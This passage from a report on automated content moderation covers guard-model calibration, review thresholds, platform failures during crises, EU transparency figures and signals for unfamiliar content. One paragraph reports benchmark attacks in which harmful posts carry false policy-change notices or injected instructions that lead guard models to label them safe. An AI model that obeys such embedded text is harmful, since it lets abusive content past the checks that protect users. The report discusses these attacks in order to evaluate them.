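| Temperature scaling | 0.68 | 18.5% |
| Contextual calibration | 0.69 | 15.3% |
| Thermometer | 0.69 | 10.2% |

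The models in the second and third rows labelled almost equally well, but one had nearly four times the ECE of the other. The model without the similarity goal produced many more wrong labels, but its confidence scores largely reflected its higher error rate.

Temperature scaling had an ECE of 18.5%, compared with 7.9% for the new training. The researchers fitted the temperature to their own rewritten cases, and that single value probably could not fully correct the overconfidence on the outside benchmarks. Contextual calibration, which measures a model's preference for one label on an empty input and then compensates for it, did slightly better than temperature scaling. Thermometer, which trains a second model to predict the right temperature, came close to the new training, so a platform could get much of the benefit without retraining its guard model.

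### Coverage with a threshold set in advance

The researchers also tested routing. For each model, they chose a confidence threshold to maximize F1 on held-out cases from their own dataset while keeping at least 80% of decisions automatic. They then applied the same threshold to the three outside benchmarks.

| | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage without the confidence goal | 34% | 42% | 41% |
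| F1 of those automatic decisions | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Coverage with the confidence goal | 73% | 78% | 76% |
| F1 of those automatic decisions | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The badly calibrated model sent more cases to review, even though its confidence was far too high. This can happen when confidence drops on new cases and falls below the review threshold. Suppose a model returns 0.995 on familiar cases and the platform reviews anything below 0.99. On a new format, the model returns 0.95 and is right 65% of the time. Its ECE on that format is 0.30, but every case goes to a reviewer.

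*UniGuard* treats the higher coverage as a success, because the threshold worked roughly as intended and reviewers had less to read. A platform worried about unfamiliar posts might prefer the other model, which decided fewer cases alone but did better on them. The table doesn't show which model is better at giving its mistakes lower confidence than its correct decisions, because that would require comparing the models at the same coverage. F1 also ignores harmless cases that a model correctly allows, so it doesn't give the selective risk. But the result is an important exception to the idea that a high ECE on new material means reviewers will never see it.

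The researchers say they do not claim that their model is robust to entirely new safety domains, tools or policies. Of the kinds of unfamiliar input they list, the closest to a new harm on a platform is a new kind of violation in a familiar format, but they did not test it. Their method also has no obvious way to help with coded terms, because an advertisement for zibs contains the unknown word whether it appears as a post, a chat or an agent record.

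Another remedy is to train a second model to judge whether the guard model's decision is right. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains such models on one guard model's past mistakes and tests them on 13 datasets held out from training. All of them did better than assuming that the guard model was always right, but even the best was not well calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.206.

### Harms outside a guard model's coverage

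Some guard models cover only a few kinds of harm, and their failures on other kinds are indirect evidence of how models handle new categories. For example, ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of the harmful items in Hu's benchmark. Whether reviewers would have seen those items depends on how confident the model was.

Hu did not report the confidence of the misses separately, but the published averages put a limit on ShieldGemma's average confidence across all items. ShieldGemma wrongly flagged 3.8% of the harmless items. The test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, so its overall accuracy was about 73%. Its ECE was 0.178. A model's average confidence cannot exceed its accuracy by more than its ECE, so ShieldGemma's average confidence was at most about 0.91. Many of its misses could have been either above or below a threshold of 0.9.

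Error ranking gives a further clue. Hu averaged the error rate among automatic decisions over all levels of coverage, and ShieldGemma's result was 0.174, the worst of the four guard models tested. A random order would give its overall error rate, 0.27. If *a* is a model's accuracy, a perfect ranking would give

(1 − *a*) + *a* ln *a*

which is about 0.04 when *a* is 0.73. ShieldGemma's confidence was therefore roughly two-fifths of the way from useless to perfect. Reviewers who read its least confident decisions would have found more mistakes than they would by chance, but a large share would have escaped them. Hu has released the decision and confidence for every item, so anyone can count the confident misses at a chosen threshold.

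*Safety Reconstructed* suggests that ShieldGemma still scores many of the harmful items it misses higher than harmless ones. On chatbot responses from the BeaverTails dataset, the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions ranked harmful responses above harmless ones equally well, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.87. But at the usual cut-off of 0.5, F1 was 0.69 for the larger version and 0.25 for the smaller one. The smaller version must have scored most harmful responses below 0.5. A platform could send more of them to reviewers by lowering its "allow" threshold, but it would need labelled examples of the harms the model doesn't cover to know how far to lower it.

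The gaps are much wider in some fields than in others. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extracted over 400 categories of risk from more than 150 policy documents from companies, regulators and professional bodies. It used language models to write examples that broke a rule and similar examples that complied with it, then tested 19 guard models and moderation services on them.

The average F1 on categories drawn from Instagram's rules was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. The larger ShieldGemma model caught 29.6% of the harmful examples about messaging and posting platforms, but only 1.0% of those about finance and 1.5% of those about law. Granite Guardian 3B, a guard model from IBM, caught 86.0% of the finance examples and 74.3% of the law examples, so a guard model can detect most of them.

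Newer models cover more categories, but unevenly. Between the first and fourth versions of Llama Guard, the average F1 rose from 0.294 to 0.605 on the Instagram categories and from 0.045 to 0.692 on misinformation. But the fourth version scored slightly below the third on hate speech. On examples based on the European Union's AI Act, the second version caught 53.4% of violations and the fourth caught only 3.8%. A platform that switches to a newer guard model can therefore lose coverage.

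All these Poly-Guard results are based on the models' labels, not their probability scores. Kang and colleagues left out the scores because many commercial services do not provide them and because they saw no clear evidence that scores from language models are calibrated. The benchmark is also not a strict held-out test, since the 19 models had different training data and some may have been trained on examples of the categories they failed on.

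### Images judged under unfamiliar policies

Two image moderation benchmarks hold out policies more deliberately, though both measure labels rather than confidence. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes 28 policies written for settings such as family apps, medical education and journalism. For example, a medical site might allow nudity in teaching material, while a family app bans it. The same image appears with different policies and different correct answers.

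Two guard models trained on policies from one family were tested on 16 policies from that family and 12 held-out ones. The evaluation used F1 and a score based on pairs. Each pair shows the model one image under two policies, one that allows it and one that blocks it. The model gets credit only if it is right under both, so a model that ignores the policy always scores zero.

| | F1, training family | F1, held-out policies | Pair score, held-out policies |
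|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 0.868 | 0.670 | 70.4% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 0.856 | 0.478 | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.670 | 0.742 | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.525 | 0.270 | 11.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.292 | 0.099 | 1.1% |
| People | 0.891 | 0.911 | – |

The two trained models were almost equally good on familiar policies, but the smaller one's score fell far more on the held-out ones. People and Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better on the held-out policies, so those policies were not harder in general. But some other untrained models did much worse on them, so part of the trained models' drop may come from the choice of images and rules. The pair scores show that Llama Guard 4 almost never changed its answer correctly when the policy changed, so giving it a new rule would have had little effect.

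In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a general-purpose model on one policy at a time and tested it on five, from very permissive to very strict. Every image is safe under the most permissive policy, so its training examples had only one answer. Ordinary training on them produced a model that called every image safe and scored zero on the other four policies. Training on the strictest policy raised F1 on that policy from 0.70 to 0.84 but reduced accuracy on the most permissive one from 47% to 41%. The test used only about 60 pairs of images, so small differences mean little.

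QwenGuard-7B, an existing guard model, had an F1 of 0.85 on the benchmark that matches its training but an average score of only 0.33 across the five policies. A general-purpose model of similar size scored 0.57 on the same benchmark and averaged 0.49 across the policies. In one example, QwenGuard-7B labelled a picture of an antique revolver in a museum unsafe, although the policy it was given expressly allowed historical displays. Piao and colleagues conclude that such models learn the policy in their training data and apply it regardless of their instructions.

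### Written policies supplied at run time

Several newer guard models take the policy as part of their input, so a platform can add a rule without retraining. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark of this ability, lists GPT-OSS-Safeguard and DynaGuard among these models. This is close to a full solution for the film forum that bans spoilers from Monday, because the forum knows exactly what has changed and can state it in a sentence before the first affected post arrives. It can also add a rule against fake ticket sales.

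The model still has to apply the rule correctly and give low confidence when it might be wrong. The results above cast doubt on both, since trained image models lost accuracy on unfamiliar policies and DynaGuard was badly calibrated on some of them. Training with written policies helps, but mostly on similar policies. In *UniGuard*, adding training examples based on PolicyGuardBench's policies raised F1 on that benchmark from 0.65 to 0.70, while F1 on DynaBench stayed at about 0.75.

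People can also write posts that interfere with how a model reads its rules. In some of the *POLY-GUARD* attacks, a harmful example includes a false notice that the risk categories have changed. Other attacks distract the model with an extra task or give it new instructions. *POLY-GUARD* tested these attacks on harmful examples that five strong guard models had all flagged before the attacks were added. With the attacks, Granite Guardian 5B classified 92.8% of the examples as safe, and WildGuard 19.8%. These rates combine all the attack types, so they do not show how well the false notices work alone.

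A written policy helps only after somebody has noticed the harm. Until the platform adds a rule against fake tickets, a model that follows the policy should classify the advertisement as breaking no listed rule. It may do so with a confidence of 0.99 and be right, so neither its calibration nor its error ranking would reveal a problem. The platform could include a general rule against anything likely to cause serious harm, but the model would then have to detect the fraud without a description of it.

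Coded terms are harder still, because a model can miss a violation that the policy already covers. If a marketplace bans vapes and a seller advertises them as "zibs", the model can allow the post even if it interprets the policy correctly. The marketplace could add "zibs" to the policy text as soon as a moderator learns the word. But if the model confidently allows every advertisement that uses it, moderators will have to learn it from user reports or another source outside the review queue.

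## What happened on platforms during sudden events

During past crises, platforms' automated systems have left up harmful posts and removed harmless ones without human review. Some of these mistakes were probably confident errors, but platforms rarely publish the confidence scores behind their decisions. They publish the numbers of removals, appeals and restored posts, which don't show how confident the systems were. Other failures in a crisis can look the same to users, as these invented examples show.

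| What fails | How it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | A wrong decision gets a score too extreme for review | A model gives a new scam a harm score of 0.03 |
| Policy | The system applies a rule correctly, but the rule is a bad fit | A ban on graphic footage removes evidence of a war crime |
| Staffing | A post needs a reviewer, and none is free | A post scored 0.6 waits in the queue for a week |
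| Matching | A tool that looks for copies of a known video misses one | Somebody films the video from a television screen |

### The Christchurch attack video

In March 2019 a terrorist attacked mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook for about 17 minutes. Facebook's classifiers did not flag the broadcast. The company's explanation, in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), was that its systems needed many thousands of examples to learn a type of content, and that attacks like this are rare. The footage also resembled video games, and Rosen argues that reviewers could miss the real attack if the systems flagged thousands of harmless game streams.

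If the video scored no higher than a game stream, a threshold low enough to catch it would have flagged game streams too. But Facebook did not publish a score, and its classifiers may have had no category for such a video.

No user reported the video during the broadcast, and the first report came 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook sped up review of recently ended broadcasts only when a user reported them for suicide. The user who reported this video gave another reason, so the report went through a different procedure. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, after about 4,000 views. The slow handling of reports was a failure of procedure, regardless of the video's score.

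Copies of the video caused a separate problem. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after users had posted them. Its tools had missed about a fifth of the copies it eventually found at upload, and nobody knows how many it never found. Some users edited the video to get past the matching tools, while others filmed their screens or shared clips from news sites. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and began to match the soundtrack as well as the picture. The policy was clear throughout, since Facebook had banned the footage even in news reports.

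### YouTube with fewer reviewers

In 2020 the pandemic kept many of YouTube's reviewers away from work. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company's software normally flags videos and sends them to reviewers, who clear millions of them every quarter. With fewer reviewers, YouTube could either limit enforcement to what they could handle or let the software remove more videos without human review. It chose the second option, knowing that the software would take down some harmless videos.

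YouTube removed 11 million videos between April and June, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). YouTube says this was more than double the previous quarter's number. In violent extremism and child safety, where it deliberately accepted lower accuracy, removals more than tripled.

According to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and YouTube restored 161,000 videos, about four times as many as before. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%.

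These numbers give only a wide range for the error rate. The restored videos were about 1.5% of all removals, so at least that share of removals was wrong if YouTube decided the appeals correctly. If the removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the share would be about half. The true figure is probably somewhere between, because people who broke no rule have more reason to appeal.

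When YouTube removed a video without human review, it issued a strike, a formal penalty against the account, only if it was very confident that the video broke its rules. A platform can restore a video fairly easily, so it may accept less certainty for a removal than for a penalty.

YouTube was short of reviewers and started to remove videos on evidence that would normally have sent them to human review. Nothing in its account of the change suggests that its scores had become less informative.

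### Lower thresholds after 7 October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel began its military campaign in Gaza, violent content surged on Facebook and Instagram. Meta responded by lowering the confidence its classifiers needed to remove a post. The Oversight Board, an independent organisation whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, lists four affected policies: violent and graphic content, hate speech, violence and incitement, and bullying and harassment. The change covered posts from Israel and Gaza in every language. Meta had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December.

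The Board gives no figures for the thresholds, but an invented example shows what such a change does. Suppose a platform scores 100,000 posts during a crisis. The harmful posts include a familiar kind and a new kind that the model mostly misclassifies.

| Harm score | Harmful, familiar kind | Harmful, new kind | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 600 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0 | 200 |
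| 0.1 to 0.7 | 80 | 10 | 1,770 |
| Below 0.1 | 20 | 190 | 96,800 |

With a removal threshold of 0.9, the platform removes 630 posts, and 30 of these removals (5%) are wrong. With a threshold of 0.7, it removes 1,130 posts, and 230 of the removals (20%) are wrong. The lower threshold catches 300 more harmful posts but also removes 200 more harmless ones. Reviewers could separate the two groups if they had time to read those 500 posts.

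Neither threshold catches any of the 200 posts of the new kind. Even a threshold of 0.1 would catch only ten of them, and two-thirds of all removals would then be wrong. Moving a threshold changes how the platform acts on a score, so it cannot help with posts whose scores do not reflect the harm.

A sudden rise in harm can justify lowering a threshold, as the earlier calculation for fake flood appeals showed. But that calculation assumes that harmless posts look the same as before. In a war, many people share graphic footage to condemn what it shows, and their posts can look much like the ones a platform wants to remove.

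### Two removed videos

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2024) concerns a video posted by an Instagram user in November 2023. It appeared to show the aftermath of a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City, with dead and injured people, including children. Meta's systems removed it without human review under a rule against showing internal organs. The user appealed, and the systems rejected the appeal, also without human review, because classifiers showed "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules.

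After the Board chose the case, Meta said it could not tell whether the video showed internal organs. It added that the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen either way, because the user was raising awareness.

The classifiers were highly confident about a video that Meta's own staff later called borderline, which is strong evidence of a confident error. Meta also used classifier confidence to decide the appeal, so the user never got an independent check.

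The Board suggests that the lower threshold may have contributed to the removal. But if confidence was in fact high, the video might have exceeded the old threshold too. Nobody outside Meta can tell without the score and both thresholds.

Policy was also part of the problem, because the rule on internal organs did not let reviewers apply a warning screen, even when a user was raising awareness. Meta's automated systems did not appear able to apply one in such cases either, and the Board could not establish whether those systems could send the posts to reviewers. A classifier could therefore have correctly detected internal organs and still caused a wrongful removal.

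The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* describes a different kind of failure, which came from Meta's policy. A Facebook user posted a video of a woman begging her kidnappers for her life during the 7 October attack, to show people the horror of what had happened. Meta had already added the footage to a matching bank, a store of known videos that its systems use to find and remove copies automatically. Its policy banned footage of the moment of a terrorist attack on visible victims, even in posts that condemned the attack. The tool matched the video correctly and the removal followed the policy, so a better confidence score would not have changed the outcome.

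The Board agreed with the original ban but found that Meta was too slow to relax it. Hostages' families had begun to share such videos to raise awareness. Around 20 October Meta started to allow them behind a warning screen, but only from accounts in a programme that guarantees extra human review. Other users had to wait until 16 November, partly because Meta was unsure how many posts its reviewers could handle.

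### Posts left up during riots in Britain

In the summer of 2024, riots broke out across Britain after a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport and false rumours spread that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker. The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) covers three Facebook posts from that period. One called in plain words for people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where migrants lived. The other two used images that were probably AI-generated. One showed a giant man in a British flag T-shirt chasing Muslim men, and gave a time and place for a gathering. The other showed four Muslim men, one with a knife, chasing a crying toddler.

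Users reported all three posts, and Meta's automated tools classified them as within the rules. When the users appealed, automated systems confirmed the decisions. No one at Meta reviewed the posts until the Board had chosen the cases.

Meta then removed the text post but decided both images complied with its policies. The Board disagreed and ordered Meta to remove them. It criticised Meta's guidance for reviewers as too formulaic and written mainly for text. Human review would probably have fixed only one of the three mistakes, because Meta's experts also made the other two.

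The text post may have been a confident error, but Meta published no score for it. New slang would not explain such an error, because the post contained none.

Meta also responded late: the riots began on 30 July, but it did not designate Britain a high-risk location until 6 August, after all three posts had appeared. The Board recommended that, in a crisis, Meta should flag to its in-house reviewers any posts that could lead to imminent violence, and that these reviewers should then guide the wider review teams. A rule based on a post's subject could send the post to a reviewer even when the model rates it harmless with high confidence, but a person or system would still have to recognise the subject.

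### Higher thresholds from 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced changes meant to allow more speech. It later reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. The R Street Institute quotes Meta as saying that a main reason was "requiring more confidence" before removing content. Meta had also disabled some automated systems that removed too much content.

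In the invented example, raising the threshold from 0.7 back to 0.9 would cut wrongful removals from 230 to 30 but leave up 300 more harmful posts unless reviewers removed them. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) describes the rise in harmful content after Meta's change and notes that Meta did not explain how it calculated the 50% figure.

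A platform that removes half as many posts will make half as many wrongful removals, even if its decisions are no more accurate. Social Media Today makes a similar point and adds that Meta's proactive detection of bullying and harassment fell by 20% over three quarters.

Meta has since published a better measure called precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct, which staff estimate by checking a sample (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026, so about one action in eleven on Facebook was wrong.

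The same mistakes look much rarer as a share of all content. Meta said in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had removed less than 1% of the content on its platforms. If about a tenth of those removals were wrong, wrongful removals were roughly 0.1% of all content, close to the upper limit Meta later gave.

Precision does not measure the harm that a platform leaves up. An advertisement for "zibs", the invented code word for vapes, would not enter Meta's sample if the model had allowed it. Prevalence, an estimate of the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts, does cover such advertisements.

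Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from about 0.15% to 0.20% on Facebook and from about 0.09% to 0.14% on Instagram. Meta attributes the increase to "real world events". It does not say whether its systems missed a larger share of violent posts or the same share of a larger number of posts.

Measured prevalence also depends on who labels the sample. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent increase in nudity on Instagram to changes in reviewers' training and workflows. Meta is also starting to use AI to measure prevalence. If the measuring model and the moderation model both misread "zibs", the advertisements will stay up and will not be counted in the statistics.

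### Language models and fewer reviewers

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on reviewers from outside companies. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools use large language models. In June, The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Meta wanted AI to do more than 90% of the review work for certain formats by the end of the year.

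Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company's new systems can respond faster to real-world events and adapt to fast-changing code words, emoji meanings and slang. In an early test, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also says it compares each model with its most experienced reviewers before deployment and monitors it for unexpected changes afterwards. These could be real improvements, but the published results measure labels and do not show how confident the systems are when they misread a new term.

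Meta considers AI well suited to areas where people constantly change tactics, such as drug sales and scams, where sellers also have good reason to invent code words. People will still handle decisions such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta reserved these decisions for people because a mistake would be serious, but choosing cases this way does not help with a drug advertisement that looks like an ordinary sale.

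By November the results were in dispute. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees complained to the Guardian that review teams had shrunk, some by half, and that the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because average performance across all posts can improve while decisions about a small group of unusual posts get worse.

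Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that Meta restricted the Brazilian president Lula's campaign, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Florida Senate candidate that autumn. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. This does not show that its models were overconfident, because such errors can have other causes. In late 2025, an ordinary software bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals.

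AI has also created new kinds of harm, such as "nudify" apps, which turn photographs of real people into fake nude or sexual images without their consent. Meta says it removed over 344,000 advertisements for such apps between November 2025 and January 2026 and sent legal demands to 46 companies. The number could be high because Meta's systems detect these advertisements well or because a great many are submitted. Meta doesn't report how many ran undetected or what scores they received, and both figures would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

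### Error rates under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. The first reports in a common format cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures from the eight largest social media platforms. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system catches.

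| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' videos | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100%, even though its systems missed almost half of the rule-breaking posts, because such posts are rare. If 2,000 of 1,000,000 posts break a rule, a system with Facebook's precision and recall catches 1,040 of them, misses 960 and wrongly flags about 43 harmless posts. It still classifies about 99.9% of all posts correctly.

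YouTube's recall of 0.15% is so low that it probably depends on what the company counts as an automated decision. Ranking the platforms by these figures would be a mistake.

The law requires platforms to split the figures by language. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. The required figures are not split by confidence or by how new the content is, so they cannot show whether errors rise when a new term appears or whether those errors escape review.

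Outsiders also can't reliably tell which decisions were automatic. Platforms must send a record of each restriction to a public database, and the eight platforms sent about 630 million in those six months. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no records as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its records as involving no automation, although it had acted almost immediately. Without this information, researchers cannot calculate coverage or selective risk.

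Appeals offer a partial check on moderation mistakes. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* argues that if a platform starts removing more innocent posts, appeals should rise, and that their success rate also matters. Both numbers rose at YouTube in 2020. But appeals reveal only mistaken restrictions that users notice and contest. The public database also misses posts that platforms wrongly allow, because platforms send it a record only when they restrict a post. If a model confidently allows an advertisement for zibs and nobody reports it, the mistake appears in neither the database nor the appeal figures.

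## Signals that detect unfamiliar content

A platform could catch more confident errors if it also scored how unfamiliar each post is, and sent a post to review when the model's confidence was low or the unfamiliarity score was high. Researchers have built such signals from the distance between a post and the training data, from disagreement between a model's answers, and from a model's past mistakes. Most of the tests below measure how well a signal picks decisions for review, not just how accurate the model's labels are, but none isolates new slang in moderation.

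### Distance from the training posts

A language model turns each post into a vector, a long list of numbers, and similar posts usually get nearby vectors. A common measure of unfamiliarity is the Mahalanobis distance. It compares a new post's vector *h* with the average vector μ of the training posts that have a given label:

distance = (*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)

The matrix Σ describes how widely the training vectors spread in each direction. If a vector had only one number, with a standard deviation of 2, a post 6 units from the average would score 6²/2² = 9. The platform calculates the distance for every label and keeps the smallest.

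Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, tested this signal on five toxicity datasets with a classifier built on the language model ELECTRA. Each number below is the sum of the errors left among automatic decisions at every level of coverage. Lower numbers are better, and they are comparable only within a row.

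| Dataset | Confidence | Distance | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 27.2 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
| ToxiGen | 71.0 | 66.2 | 63.7 |
| Jigsaw | 112.1 | 101.0 | 95.1 |
| Twitter | 887.1 | 912.9 | 878.3 |
| ImplicitHate | 380.2 | 386.1 | 386.0 |

Distance more than halved the score on ParaDetox. Most of the other differences are no larger than the variation between training runs, but on Jigsaw a second classifier, built on BERT, did clearly worse with distance than with confidence. Distance also did slightly worse on the Twitter data, whose test set consists of tweets that raters disagreed about. A disputed joke can closely resemble the training posts, in which case distance would not flag it for review.

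The combined signal ranks posts near the training data by confidence alone. For posts further away, it uses a weighted average of their confidence and distance ranks. Computing the signal added less than 5% to the model's running time, while an ensemble of separately trained models added 400%.

The combined signal brought its largest gains on ParaDetox and ToxiGen, where the test posts were hardest to tell apart from the training posts. Vazhentsev and colleagues measured this by training another classifier to separate the two sets, which had almost no success on those datasets and some success on Jigsaw, Twitter and ImplicitHate. One would expect larger gains where the two sets differ, since distance should help most there. The team suggests that distance alone already handles the errors caused by a shift. This doesn't fit their own results well, because the distance method in that comparison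 scored 170.7 on Jigsaw, far worse than plain confidence.

### Two unfamiliar posts

A more elaborate method looks at individual training posts as well as averages. Schmaltz (2026), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, replaces the usual formula for confidence with one that uses three quantities:

- *q* is a count of the nearest training posts, starting from the closest. The count stops at the first post that the model got wrong or that has a different label from the new decision.
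- *d* runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the nearest training post is unusually far away. If only 2% of labelled posts held out from training were further from their own nearest neighbour, *d* is 0.02.
- *m* is the top label's lead over the other label in raw score.

For a choice between two labels, the formula is

confidence = 1 / (1 + (2 + *q*)^(−*dm*))

The ordinary formula uses *e*, about 2.72, instead of 2 + *q*, and its *d* is always 1. The table shows both formulas applied to an advertisement for zibs and a post that uses "pigeons" as an insult. The model allows both posts, with a lead of 3.5.

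| | "Zibs, ten each, collection only" | "The pigeons are back again" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Matching neighbours, *q* | 3 | 50 |
| Distance term, *d* | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| New confidence | 0.53 | above 0.999 |

The strange word makes the advertisement unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence drops sharply and the advertisement goes to a reviewer. The insult, however, closely resembles harmless remarks about birds that were all correctly allowed, so the model becomes even more confident in allowing it. Schmaltz acknowledges in a footnote that the method needs outside information when the correct label for the same text changes.

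The advertisement might escape review too. If the model places it close to "Mugs, ten each, collection only", it could have the same *q* and *d* as the insult. Reviewers' mistakes would make this more likely, because once a few advertisements for zibs enter the training data labelled "harmless", new ones have close neighbours that the model apparently got right.

Schmaltz tested the method on sentiment, not moderation. The models were trained on film reviews, then classified both new film reviews and social media posts as positive or negative. Each method made an automatic decision only when its estimated probability of being right was at least 95%. The results below are for Phi-3.5, a small language model.

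| Method | Coverage, film reviews | Correct | Coverage, social media | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 98% | 93% | 96% | 78% |
| Temperature scaling | 90% | 95% | 79% | 84% |
| Extra trained layer, ordinary confidence | 84% | 99% | 9% | 85% |
| Schmaltz's full method | 68% | 99% | 1% | 100% |

Using ordinary confidence scores, the model still decided nearly all of the unfamiliar posts itself and got more than a fifth of them wrong. Schmaltz's method avoided these mistakes by sending 99% of the posts to review, including the many that the model would have judged correctly. Much of the increase in reviews came from the extra layer. Without the new formula, that layer cut the share of posts the model decided to 9%, but only 85% of those decisions were correct, well below the target.

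The full method also sets a minimum for a version of *q*, chosen on labelled data so that accuracy reaches the target for each label. On a set of true-or-false statements, the search found no such minimum for the larger model, Mixtral, so the method automated no decisions. A platform with this result would learn before launch that its model was too weak for the target. The method requires access to the model's internal vectors, which commercial services may not provide. Schmaltz suggests running the output of those services through an open model and using that model's vectors instead.

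### Rules that combine confidence and unfamiliarity

A disputed joke and an advertisement for zibs both need review, for different reasons. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for catching both kinds of post. It sends a post to review when

(1 − *a* − *b*) × (1 − confidence) + *b* × *R* > *a*

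Here *a* is the penalty for reviewing a familiar post, *b* is the penalty for automatically deciding an unfamiliar one, and *R* is how many times more likely the post is to appear among unfamiliar content than among familiar content. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.1. The joke has a confidence of 0.6 and an *R* of 0.1, so the left side is 0.33 and the joke goes to review. The advertisement for zibs has a confidence of 0.97 and an *R* of 2, so the left side is 0.22 and it also goes to review. The insult about pigeons has a confidence of 0.97 and an *R* of 0.1, so the left side is 0.03 and it does not go to review.

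Confidence alone can provably fail completely when a category is missing from training. Suppose a post has a 90% chance of being ticket fraud, a 9.7% chance of being an ordinary sale and a 0.3% chance of being a threat. A model with no category for fraud rescales the other two probabilities to add up to 100%, which gives a confidence of 0.97 in "ordinary sale". It would give the same 0.97 if the chance of fraud were zero and the other two labels kept the same ratio, so no confidence threshold can separate the two cases.

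Nobody can calculate *R*, because that would require a sample of content that does not exist yet. Narasimhan and colleagues substitute existing measures of unfamiliarity, and the results of their image tests depended heavily on which measure they used. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and mixed in unfamiliar images. Their score covers both ordinary mistakes and unfamiliar images that the network failed to reject, and lower is better. When the unfamiliar images were house numbers, the score fell from 0.318 with confidence alone to 0.223 or 0.204, depending on the measure. On images of textures, one measure lowered the score from 0.350 to 0.241 and the other raised it to 0.461. In a test with a larger network, the measure that did well on textures did worse than confidence alone on all eight sets of unfamiliar images.

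They also trained a version on samples of unfamiliar images. It often did best when the test images came from the same source as those samples, but the versions trained only on familiar images often did better when the sources differed. A detector trained on last year's code words could have the same problem with this year's.

Liang and colleagues try to avoid measuring unfamiliarity separately. Their simplest score is the margin, the top label's raw score minus the runner-up's. They reason that a post from an unknown category should produce no clear winner. The margin avoided a problem that most other scores had in a test mixing ordinary photographs with ones from unknown categories. Among the few images those scores rated most trustworthy, the error rate was almost as high as in the whole set.

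The margin would be more useful for a classifier with many categories than for a typical guard model, which has only two labels. With two labels, ordinary confidence depends only on the margin, so both scores rank posts in the same order. An advertisement for zibs that the model confidently labels "safe" therefore has a large margin too.

### Disagreement between two versions of a post

Another signal is a difference between the model's results for two versions of the same post, in which case the post is sent to review. UniGuard's training method, described earlier, uses similar inconsistencies to lower a model's confidence. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan, 2026) tests the signal directly, using 3,017 English texts from a hate-speech benchmark and automatically generated versions that mix Tamil and English.

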